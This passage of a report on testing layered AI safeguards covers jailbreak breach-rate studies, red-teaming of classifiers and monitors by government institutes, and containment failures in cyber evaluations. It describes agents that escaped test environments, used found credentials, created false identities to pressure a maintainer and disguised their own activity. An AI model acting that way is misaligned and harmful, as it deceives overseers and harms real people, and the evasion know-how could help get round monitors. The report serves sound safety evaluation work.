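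A strong layer's miss rate may be too low to measure, but a tester can still collect prompts known to get past that layer and send them to the other layers. If a second layer catches 90 of 100 such prompts, it is a useful backup for that kind of attack. The prompts should come from several attack methods.

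## What measurements of whole stacks have found

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) shows how heavily a stack can depend on one layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, and used an automated search to look for prompts that got past them. With all seven on, 2% of attempts ended in a breach. Without the guard classifier, a separate model that checks both the prompt and the answer, the breach rate was 57%. With all seven off, it was 74%.

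### A stack that depends on one layer

Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and ran every search three times, giving 300 attempts for each combination of layers. Their two automated searches both adapt their prompts to the safeguards in place. A language model that took no part in the searches graded the answers.

Two of the seven layers filter the prompt's wording. One blocks text to which Vicuna assigns low probability, and the other uses a simple statistic to look for unusual tokens. Two probes read Vicuna's activations, one early in the network and one midway through. The refusal-priming instruction tells the model to refuse more readily. The perturbation layer runs the model on four slightly garbled copies of the prompt and returns a refusal or an answer, whichever most of the copies produced. The seventh layer is the guard classifier.

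| Layers switched on | Breach rate, first search | Breach rate, second search | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal-priming instruction | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Midway probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Perturbation layer | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |
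| All except the guard classifier | 57% | not reported | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | not reported | 83% |

Against the first search, the guard classifier alone allowed 9 breaches in 300 attempts and the full stack allowed 7. Testing the guard classifier alone is the same as removing the other six layers from the full stack, so removing those six made no measurable difference. Removing the guard classifier raised the breach rate by 55 percentage points. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had removed the six one at a time, they would probably have found almost no effect, because the guard classifier would have hidden each layer's contribution.

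Without the guard classifier, the six layers together lowered the breach rate from 74% to 57%. Used alone, only the perturbation layer changed the breach rate by more than the margin of error, compared with the undefended arm.

One of those five, the midway probe, blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in plain language, but none of the 300 prompts that the first search generated against it. Alotaibi and Ahmed had also set the filters and probes to block only about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. Stricter thresholds might have stopped more attacks, but also caused more false refusals.

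They repeated the experiment on Llama 2, an open model of the same size that refuses far more readily. In the first search, none of the 300 attempts caused a breach with all seven layers on. The breach rate was 6.3% with only the guard classifier off and 14.7% with no added safeguards. It was 5.3% with only the refusal-priming instruction on, so the six weaker layers together did no better than the best of them alone.

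The zero result on Llama 2 is weak evidence that the stack works, because the stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts in the test. Llama 2 refused about four fifths of them even without the added safeguards.

### Whether the weaker layers failed together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether six weak layers with different methods fail on different requests. For every pair of layers, they calculated φ, the correlation between the two layers' misses, using separate attacks on each layer.

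Among the 15 pairs of layers on Vicuna that did not include the guard classifier, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The baseline, φ between repeated attacks on the undefended model, averaged 0.62 across three estimates that ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Five pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.03. The study therefore found no evidence that any two layers share a weakness specific to those layers.

It did not find that the layers are independent either, since φ was far above 0. The comparison also gives little idea of how two effective layers would behave, because five of the six layers hardly hindered the search. Comparing two of those five is almost the same as comparing two attacks on the undefended model, so one would expect a φ close to the baseline.

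Differences in task difficulty accounted for most of the correlation on Vicuna. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often attacks on each task succeeded without safeguards, the average φ fell from 0.59 to 0.17, a drop of 71%. A second method, based on a statistical model of task difficulty, attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty. The share was only 34% on Llama 2, and 48% when the second search attacked Vicuna, so developers can't apply any of these figures to another stack.

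On Llama 2, attacks succeeded too rarely to give a usable baseline. The three estimates of it were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the first estimate, and no pair of layers exceeded it, which appeared to confirm the result on Vicuna. The third run added the two lower estimates, and that conclusion no longer held. Testers who compare layers with such a baseline need more than two runs to estimate it.

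The six pairs on Vicuna that included the guard classifier had a φ between 0.01 and 0.11, but φ could not have been much higher because the classifier missed so few attempts.

### Predicting the stack from its parts

Attacking a whole stack takes a lot of work, so a developer may want to predict its breach rate from tests of single layers. Multiplying the six weaker layers' breach rates on Vicuna gives about 14%, far below the measured 57%. This is partly because about a quarter of the attempts fail even without safeguards, and multiplying counts those failures six times.

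Alotaibi and Ahmed made a better prediction by counting the tasks on which the search had beaten all six layers when attacking each one separately. This predicted a breach rate of 47%, still 10 points too low. They also attacked four pairs of layers, and the measured breach rates were 7 to 9 points above the predictions. For the six weaker layers on Llama 2, the predicted rate was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%.

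They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, which tests of single layers cannot detect. Chance in the search could explain much of it, however. A search that succeeds on 74% of tasks does not succeed on the same 74% every time. With a φ of 0.62 between runs, two attacks on the undefended model would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67,

or 67% of the tasks. That is also the prediction for the two probes together. Neither probe blocked any prompt that the search had written against it, so they had little opportunity to interact. The measured breach rate for the pair was 75%, about the same as with no safeguards. Requiring success in six separate searches would lower the prediction further, even if the layers had no effect on each other.

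Both explanations support attacking the assembled stack. The predictions also overstated the value of depth. None of the four pairs had a lower breach rate than its stronger layer alone. The six layers together had a breach rate of 57%, compared with 65% for the best single layer, but the predicted improvement was more than twice as large.

### How a second adversary changed the ranking

The guard classifier's breach rate rose from 3% under the first search to 19% under the second, even though the second tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per task and the first tried 720. The rate was 22%, 17% and 19% in the three runs, so the increase was not due to one unusual run.

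The small budget does explain why the second search did worse against most other layers and against no safeguards. The two searches also succeeded on different tasks. The second got past the guard classifier in 55 attempts where the first failed, and the first got past it in 6 where the second failed. An attacker who could use both searches would have got past the classifier in 64 of 300 attempts, or 21%.

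The refusal-priming instruction and the guard classifier swapped ranks between the two searches. Against the first search, the instruction was no better than having no safeguard, and it made the model refuse 39% of harmless prompts, so a developer might have removed it. But it had the lowest breach rate of any layer against the second search, 7% compared with 22% with no safeguard. It is unknown whether it would hold up if the second search had a larger budget.

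The full stack's 2% breach rate was measured using only the first search. The guard classifier provided almost all of the stack's protection against that search, and the second search beat the classifier six times as often as the first did, so the 2% doesn't establish the stack's breach rate against attackers in general. The other layers might have stopped the additional attacks that got past the classifier, but only running the second search against the full stack would show that.

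### Rules and AI judges

In Yang's study of safeguards on AI agents' actions (October 2026), five layers judged identical inputs, and no adversary adapted to them. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the text of the action. The other four were AI judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic.

The test set contained 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should be blocked. Yang showed the judges each action without its human-written description, because the descriptions often named the threat.

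The two judges, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, they would have had about 6 in common, but they had 29 (5.2%). The rule layer missed more actions than either judge (13.4%), but it shared only 7 misses with Claude Opus (1.3%), close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. Yang expressed the results in multiplication-equivalent layers, the number of equally strong independent layers that would have the same joint miss rate. Two judges counted as about 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and a judge with the rule layer as 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang paired GPT-5.5 with a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on part of the data, and the pair counted as only 1.3 layers when referrals to a human were treated as misses.

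A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang listed the dangerous actions that all three had failed to stop and counted how many a further layer would have stopped. Across the four lists, the rule layer stopped 86 and the remaining judge 22, with some actions counted more than once because they appear on several lists. Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud computing. This cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but its total stayed at 86 because the judges had already caught everything the new rules caught.

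### What counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, and the other layers referred between 2 and 17. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so he calculated everything both ways. The table shows the five conclusions that depended on this choice.

| Result | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
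| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Equivalent layers, GPT-5.5 with one other judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which a judge with rules clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

In the first row, GPT-5.5 is by far the best judge if referrals count as catches, but only about as good as the others if they count as misses. A company whose agents wait for human approval could reasonably use the first column.

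Counting referrals as misses instead of catches does not change which pair did better. It raises the number of dangerous actions that Haiku and Opus jointly missed from 29 to 35, while the number that the rules and Opus jointly missed stays at 7.

### Why independence was still not established

Yang's data do not establish that rules and AI judges fail independently. When referrals counted as catches, only two actions got past both the rules and GPT-5.5. The 90% interval for the odds ratio, which is 1 under independence, ran from 0.31 to 10. The data are therefore consistent with the two layers tending to miss different actions, but also with them strongly tending to miss the same ones.

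One pair, the rules and Claude Sonnet, came close to meeting the criterion for independence that Yang had set in advance. Its interval fell within the permitted range when referrals counted as misses, but the result no longer passed after Yang corrected for testing four pairs.

The choice of test cases matters more than the statistics. Yang's actions came from three collections. The developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added rules when cases in the second exposed a gap. The rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each. In the third collection, which covers cloud services and other areas that the rules did not target, it missed 46 of 87, or 53%. A pattern-matching layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

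Yang also ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code from another research team. If referrals count as misses, the rules missed 77% of them and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The rules and a judge were still less correlated with each other than two judges were, but they were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The near-independence in the main test may therefore depend partly on how well the rules fit the cases.

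When Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had replied. Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, where Sonnet 5 had missed 95, but the difference between pairs of judges and pairs with the rule layer remained. Testers should record which model answers each call, since a change of this size could easily look like the effect of removing a layer.

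### Comparing the two studies

The φ values in the two studies look alike. Yang's pairs of judges had values between 0.15 and 0.60, depending on the pair and the treatment of referrals, and the pairs without the guard classifier on Vicuna had values between 0.49 and 0.65. The resemblance means little, because Yang's layers judged the same actions and Alotaibi and Ahmed's main comparison used different prompts for each layer. (Yang cites values of 0.30 to 0.75 from an earlier version of their study; the current version replaces them.)

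Both studies found that difficult cases explain a good part of the correlation, though Yang could not determine how much. Both also found that a developer cannot choose layers by their individual scores alone. Their results seem to conflict on whether combining different kinds of layer helps. Yang found that pattern rules and AI judges complement each other, but in the other study, filters, probes and instructions together gave little protection without the guard classifier.

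Much of this difference is probably because nobody was trying to evade Yang's rules. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them, and the rules and the judge together would then miss everything that the judge misses alone. A layer that works differently from the others is useful against mistakes and careless attackers, but it must also be hard to evade to stop a determined attacker.

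Neither study measured a stack like those of the large AI companies. Alotaibi and Ahmed used two models with about 7 billion parameters, one set of harmful tasks, and single-message attacks. Only one of the researchers checked their grader's verdicts. When they replaced the disputed verdicts with that researcher's labels, the breach rates on Vicuna rose by up to 6 points, and no pair of layers remained above the baseline for φ. Yang worked alone and used actions that people or language models had written as test cases. Most of these cases came from the project that produced the rules, and three of the four main judges came from one company. Neither study removed refusal training by substituting a helpful-only model or included account-level controls.

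### Evidence from newer models

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* explains why outsiders have so little to report about the most capable models. In pilot runs, the built-in safeguards of leading commercial models reduced the breach rate to almost zero, which left little for additional layers to improve. Companies may also tighten the filters on accounts that send many harmful prompts, so a second run may test a different system. A developer that can switch off its own safeguards can avoid both problems.

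They therefore did most of their work on older models. They tested 15 defences, alone and in combination, and measured how much each reduced the breach rate on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, averaged over five attack methods. Two open output classifiers, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, reduced it by 67% and 71% on their own and by 84% together. If their failures were independent, the pair would have let through about 10% of breaches (33% × 29%), a 90% reduction. Four output classifiers together reduced the breach rate by 88%, compared with the 97% expected if their failures were independent.

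Combining safeguards at different stages came closer to the prediction but still fell short. A pair of input filters reduced breaches by 82%, and adding LlamaGuard and WildGuard as output classifiers raised the reduction to 95%. Multiplication predicts 97%, so nearly twice as many breaches remained as expected. These comparisons are rough because the figures are averages over several attack methods, and a task counted as a breach if any of several attempts succeeded. The researchers also chose the attacks for their success against unprotected models, so an adversary who targeted the classifiers might do better.

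The closest measurement on a frontier system comes from Anthropic, where Cunningham and colleagues compared three classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier was a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were separate language models, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of its size. They ranked the exchanges by each classifier's score and measured how similar the rankings were. The Haiku classifier's ranking was more similar to the smaller language model's than to the probe's.

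Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier also let fewer attacks through than averaging those of the two language models, although the probe takes almost no compute to run. All three classifiers were trained on similar data, so the probe's advantage presumably comes from using activations instead of text as input. This supports the idea that layers work better together when they take different kinds of input.

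This result falls short of a test of independence. A correlation between rankings covers all the scores, including those for exchanges that both classifiers easily recognise, and does not show how often both miss the same exchange. The researchers also combined the scores into one decision, whereas in a conventional stack either layer can block an exchange on its own. They chose the best weighting for each pair using the same exchanges on which they compared the pairs, which somewhat favours every combination.

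Anthropic also paid people to attack successive versions of the complete classifier system. The company counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Classifier system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
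| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the numbers are too small to rank the last three. At the rate of the system in the third row, the testers would have expected about two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and found one. The table also compares different designs, some of which guarded different Claude models, so it does not show the effect of removing a part from any of them.

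### What layers cost in false refusals

On Vicuna, adding the six weaker layers to the guard classifier raised the number of refusals on 100 harmless prompts from 26 to 83, while the breach rate against the first search fell only from 3% to 2%. Tests of single layers had predicted 60 refusals, so they underestimated the number of refusals as well as the breach rate.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent 400 harmless prompts from a collection designed to provoke needless refusals. Vicuna refused 16% with no added safeguards, 35% with the guard classifier, and all but two prompts with the full stack. Such prompts are harder than everyday requests, so the figures overstate how often ordinary users would be refused. They also show that a threshold chosen on everyday requests may block more harmless requests when those requests are sensitive. The midway probe, set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions,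 blocked 26 of the 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful tasks.

The best combinations in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* refused far fewer harmless prompts. The researchers sent 250 harmless prompts that could be mistaken for harmful ones to two newer small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Neither model refused any without added defences. A stack of two input filters refused 1.2%, and a stack of four classifiers refused 8.0% with GPT-5.4 mini and 7.2% with Gemini.

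The larger stack's advantage over the two filters depended on the model. It reduced breaches by 92% on GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 90% for the filters, and by 96% on Gemini, compared with 85%. A developer might accept six more refusals per hundred borderline requests for the improvement on Gemini, but not for the one on GPT-5.4 mini.

Anthropic's systems refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, mainly because almost all of that traffic is unrelated to the forbidden topics. The refusal rate also depends on how the layers are combined. In the third system in the table above, the first classifier cannot block an exchange, only send it to the second, so adding it left the refusal rate almost unchanged. A layer that can block on its own adds its false refusals to the total.

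Safeguards with the same overall refusal rate can also differ in which users they wrongly refuse. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

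## Tests by AI developers and government institutes

Developers can run ablations that outsiders cannot, because they control every layer and have helpful-only models. In an ablation Anthropic published in 2025, Sharma and colleagues sent a random tenth of the prompts from the company's bug bounty to a helpful-only model. They then measured how the breach rate fell as they added refusal training, the input classifier and the output classifier. Anthropic had built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded.

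### Anthropic's test of one layer after another

| Layers on | Breach rate |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

A grading model compared each answer with a list of key points drawn from helpful-only answers to the same question. An answer counted as a breach if it scored at least half as high as the average helpful-only answer.

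Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the prompts that worked on the helpful-only model. The bounty participants wrote these prompts for a system that already had refusal training, so they had good reason to avoid wording that Claude would refuse. Refusal training would probably have stopped a much larger share of plain requests.

The input classifier lowered the breach rate by 12 percentage points and the output classifier by only 1.5, partly because Sharma and colleagues added the output classifier second. By then only 2% of prompts were still getting through, and it stopped three quarters of those. A reader would also need the breach rate with the input classifier off and the output classifier on to tell whether the two classifiers miss the same prompts. If that rate were 3.5%, the output classifier would miss a quarter of the breaches whether or not the input classifier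 had caught them, so the misses would be independent. If it were 1%, the correlation between their misses (φ) would be about 0.28. Some correlation would not be surprising, because the two classifiers share a base model and a constitution.

The false refusal rates reported with these results are for complete systems. The early stack, which had the 0.5% breach rate, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. An improved pair of classifiers for the same forbidden topics had a lower breach rate on the same prompts and refused about 1.74% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues caution that the comparison favours the improved pair, because the bounty participants had spent weeks trying to beat the early system and had never attacked the improved one.

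The grading also affects the last row of the table. When Sharma and colleagues read the most successful bounty reports, they found that participants had mainly exploited the way the grader awarded points. Many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, so some of the remaining breaches may have been of little use to an attacker.

### The same comparison on filtered prompts

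Sharma and colleagues ran a second comparison with a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This time they built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and trained them to block information about chemical weapons. The breach rate was 86% with refusal training alone and below 5% with both classifiers added. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

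Refusal training performed about equally well in the two experiments, although its breach rate was 14% in the first and 86% in the second. The rates differ because, for the second experiment, the researchers first discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. In the first experiment, only 16% of prompts worked without safeguards, and refusal training let through about 14 of every 16 of those, or 88%. Anyone comparing breach rates from different developers needs to know whether they filtered their prompts in this way.

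In the second experiment, the researchers also tried replacing the trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, using three versions of written instructions for classifying content. The trained classifiers had a lower breach rate than all three versions, caused fewer false refusals and cost less to run.

### Comparing complete systems in 2026

In the successor paper, Cunningham and colleagues mainly compared complete systems. Their "ablation study" tested ways to train the probe. The breach rate rose when they removed two features of the training, and also when the probe read fewer layers of the neural network. These experiments show which parts of one safeguard matter, but not what happens to the other safeguards when it fails.

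Anthropic changed several things at once between the four systems that bounty participants attacked.

| System | Classifiers built from | Model guarded | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Haiku 3.5 for inputs, a smaller internal model for outputs | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 150 |
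| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | An internal model, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier together | A probe on the guarded model, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues do not think that using a different guarded model in the second row than in the first affects the comparison much, because the 2025 work found that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That assumption was reasonable for models whose refusal training stopped about one jailbreak in eight, but it would be riskier for newer models. GPT-6 Astra refuses far more known jailbreak prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so swapping one for the other could change a stack's breach rate more than a new classifier would.

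Chance could also explain the difference between the first two systems. At the first system's rate, participants would be expected to find about four high-risk vulnerabilities in the second. They found two, and a count that low would occur by chance about one time in five. The time participants needed is also weak evidence that the second system was harder to jailbreak. They found four jailbreaks that got the first system to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. They found only one such jailbreak of the second system, after 100 hours.

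Bounty results also depend on who takes part. No participant found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer every target question in about as much detail as a model without safeguards. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What outside testers could switch off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI said in September that it had given AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and helpful-only models, which are imperfect substitutes for the public models. OpenAI also switched off selected safeguards so that AISI could probe the others, and it set up further configurations as results came in.

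AISI could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring models produced while judging content. Reading it shows why a monitor allowed or blocked the content, while an ordinary attacker learns only whether an answer arrived. Each attempt therefore reveals more about the monitor's weaknesses.

The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds of attack. AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained classifiers that had misjudged content. AISI also found universal jailbreaks of the monitors, some by hand and some with automated attacks. OpenAI used these jailbreaks to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement.

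A monitor that blocks the jailbreaks its developer used to improve it may still miss new ones. The results of AISI's search for new attacks after each round of fixes are therefore better evidence of progress. According to OpenAI, account bans were suspended throughout the testing, and AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger and that defeating all of it eventually required sophisticated techniques. OpenAI's description shows that testers with this kind of access find real faults, but it doesn't show how much protection each layer provides because it gives no breach rates for the separate configurations.

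The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT agent for a different danger, that an outsider could take over a user's session. It found two software vulnerabilities and at first considered them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. CAISI then got past those protections about half the time by combining the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them. A developer who had left them unfixed because other protections covered them would have remained exposed to the combined attack.

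Anthropic also published an account of its work with AISI and CAISI. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The institutes also attacked several versions of the classifier systems that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

### Tests of safeguards and tests of capability

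Evaluators often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, not to test defence in depth. If a model fails to break into a practice network while its classifiers are on, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacked the skill or a classifier stopped it. With the classifiers off, a failure is better evidence that the model lacked the skill.

When some safeguards are switched off to test the others, a harmful answer means that the remaining safeguards failed. In a capability test, evaluators try to get the model to complete the harmful task and count its completions to measure its skill. With the classifiers disabled, SecureBio was testing a remaining safeguard, GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, when it found the fault in them. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with and without Daybreak Blue is closer to a capability test, because it measures how much of the model's skill is unavailable in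 the ordinary configuration.

Evaluators can use one set of tasks to measure a model's capabilities and test its defence in depth if they also run the tasks with the classifiers on and record what each remaining layer does. Otherwise, a high score in a capability test is weak evidence about defence in depth, since the evaluators may have removed several layers at once or told the model to behave like an attacker.

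### AISI's cyber tests of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI ran a capability test in which AI agents came close to harming people but, as far as investigators know, harmed nobody. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how seven models attacked cyber ranges (simulated networks that resemble real ones) and tried to retrieve hidden data. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had also given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

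In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of Mythos 5's actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, created several false identities, and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

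GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model used an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible, tried to get around account and request limits, and registered accounts with outside providers. It also exposed a server containing exploit code to the internet. The server did not work as intended, and OpenAI knows of no real system that contacted it.

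The runs were not independent, so nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this on its own. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Evaluators can't reset the public internet between runs the way they can reset a simulated network.

The incident also doesn't show whether the missing classifiers would have prevented the actions, because AISI designed the exercise to compare two cyber ranges, not runs with and without classifiers. AISI mainly points to other causes. The agents were persistent, and in some runs a mistake in the task description led them to believe there was no permitted solution. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had listed several systems as off limits but had not explained what the agents were allowed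 to do on the internet. It had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their operators intend, needed such a rule.

With the classifiers off and the agents connected to the internet, that training was almost the only thing that kept them from acting against real people. AISI was therefore relying on the behaviour of the same models whose limits it was testing.

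The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice them until the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Much of what limited the damage was outside AISI's control, including the maintainer who rejected the code and a member of the public who opened a suspicious file in a secure, isolated environment.

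### When the isolation itself fails

AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, but in another case that summer, one was left open by accident. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for OpenAI and other developers, told models with reduced safeguards that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them a connection. The fictional target of one exercise shared its name with a real website. An OpenAI model broke into that website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used credentials it had found to operate the site.

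Anthropic found three similar cases when it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. In each, a model had reached real systems from a test environment run by a third party. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. In one case the model published a malicious package to a public software registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it.

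Three cases in 141,000 runs is a very low rate, but multiplying such rates would be misleading, as it is with safeguard layers, because the failures can share a cause. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had disclosed all came from one fault in one test scenario. Developers that use the same evaluator share its infrastructure, so a single configuration error can remove containment for all of them at once (a common-cause failure).

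Isolation can also fail when evaluators have configured it as they intended. In the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that gave them access to software packages, then reached Hugging Face's production systems. SC Media's commentary rightly warns against treating this as the same kind of failure as Irregular's. Irregular could have found its error by checking whether its environment could reach the internet, but that check would not have revealed the proxy flaw. The second line of defence therefore has to be monitoring that detects an escape and stops the run.

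### Keeping containment separate from the layer under test

AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The same principle applies to every layer of safeguards, so before testers switch one off, they should assume that everything it used to block will now happen and make sure something else will keep the results inside the test.

For an agent, this means enforcing network limits outside the model. In Irregular's test, telling the agent that it had no internet access did not protect the website, because the environment allowed the connection. Instructions are even less reliable when the tester has substituted a helpful-only model, because the removed training may have been what made the model decline a harmful step.

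Fully bypassing a classifier stops any alerts it sends to the staff watching the test, as well as the flags that lead to bans. Shadow mode keeps the alerts, but testers who want to know whether the classifier works also need a monitor that does not depend on it.

Tests in which a model only answers questions carry a different risk, because the answers themselves may be dangerous. Sharma and colleagues limited this risk in the bug bounty by choosing ten target questions whose answers would not be hazardous. A participant who got past every layer would have shown that the stack had failed, but would have learned nothing useful for building a weapon. The drawback is that a classifier may be better or worse at recognising dangerous answers than at recognising these substitutes.

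In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices that apply similar reasoning to agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It recommends giving agents only the access that a task requires, limiting their connections to a strict list of approved destinations, and sending that traffic through a monitored gateway. It also advises operators to attack their own controls and monitors before relying on them, to have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails, and to check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents.

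Stricter containment makes a test less realistic, since real attackers can use the whole internet. Simulation partly addresses this by letting evaluators measure dangerous behaviour without giving the model a real target. On 28 September 2026 AISI published simulated tests of the behaviour that had caused the July incident. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people depend on, more often than previous OpenAI models had. But a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it, and AISI still does not know when the agents in July understood that their actions were real. It is therefore hard to tell how closely simulated results match what the same model would do on the open internet.

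### What the testers changed

On 4 August 2026 OpenAI announced that over the following weeks it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it identifies higher-risk tests and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, monitoring and credential handling, and define when a test must stop. The review matters because a developer that agrees to lower its safeguards is often the only party, apart from the evaluator, that can ask what will replace them. Anthropic's statement to Reuters, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026), was less specific. The company thanked AISI and called for a broader conversation about testing capable agents safely.

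AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and AISI could now resume most of its evaluations. In its earlier report, AISI had promised that staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and would check that tasks could be solved by the intended route.

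The second promise addresses a problem that network controls cannot solve. An agent that believes it has no permitted way to finish its task has more reason to look for a forbidden one, so a badly written task can make a serious attack on an otherwise adequate barrier more likely.

SC Media's commentary also advises companies that pay for such tests to make sure each run leaves a record of the environment's configuration. An evaluator that discovered a fault months later could then tell every customer whether their tests had used the faulty set-up.

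### Models withheld from AISI

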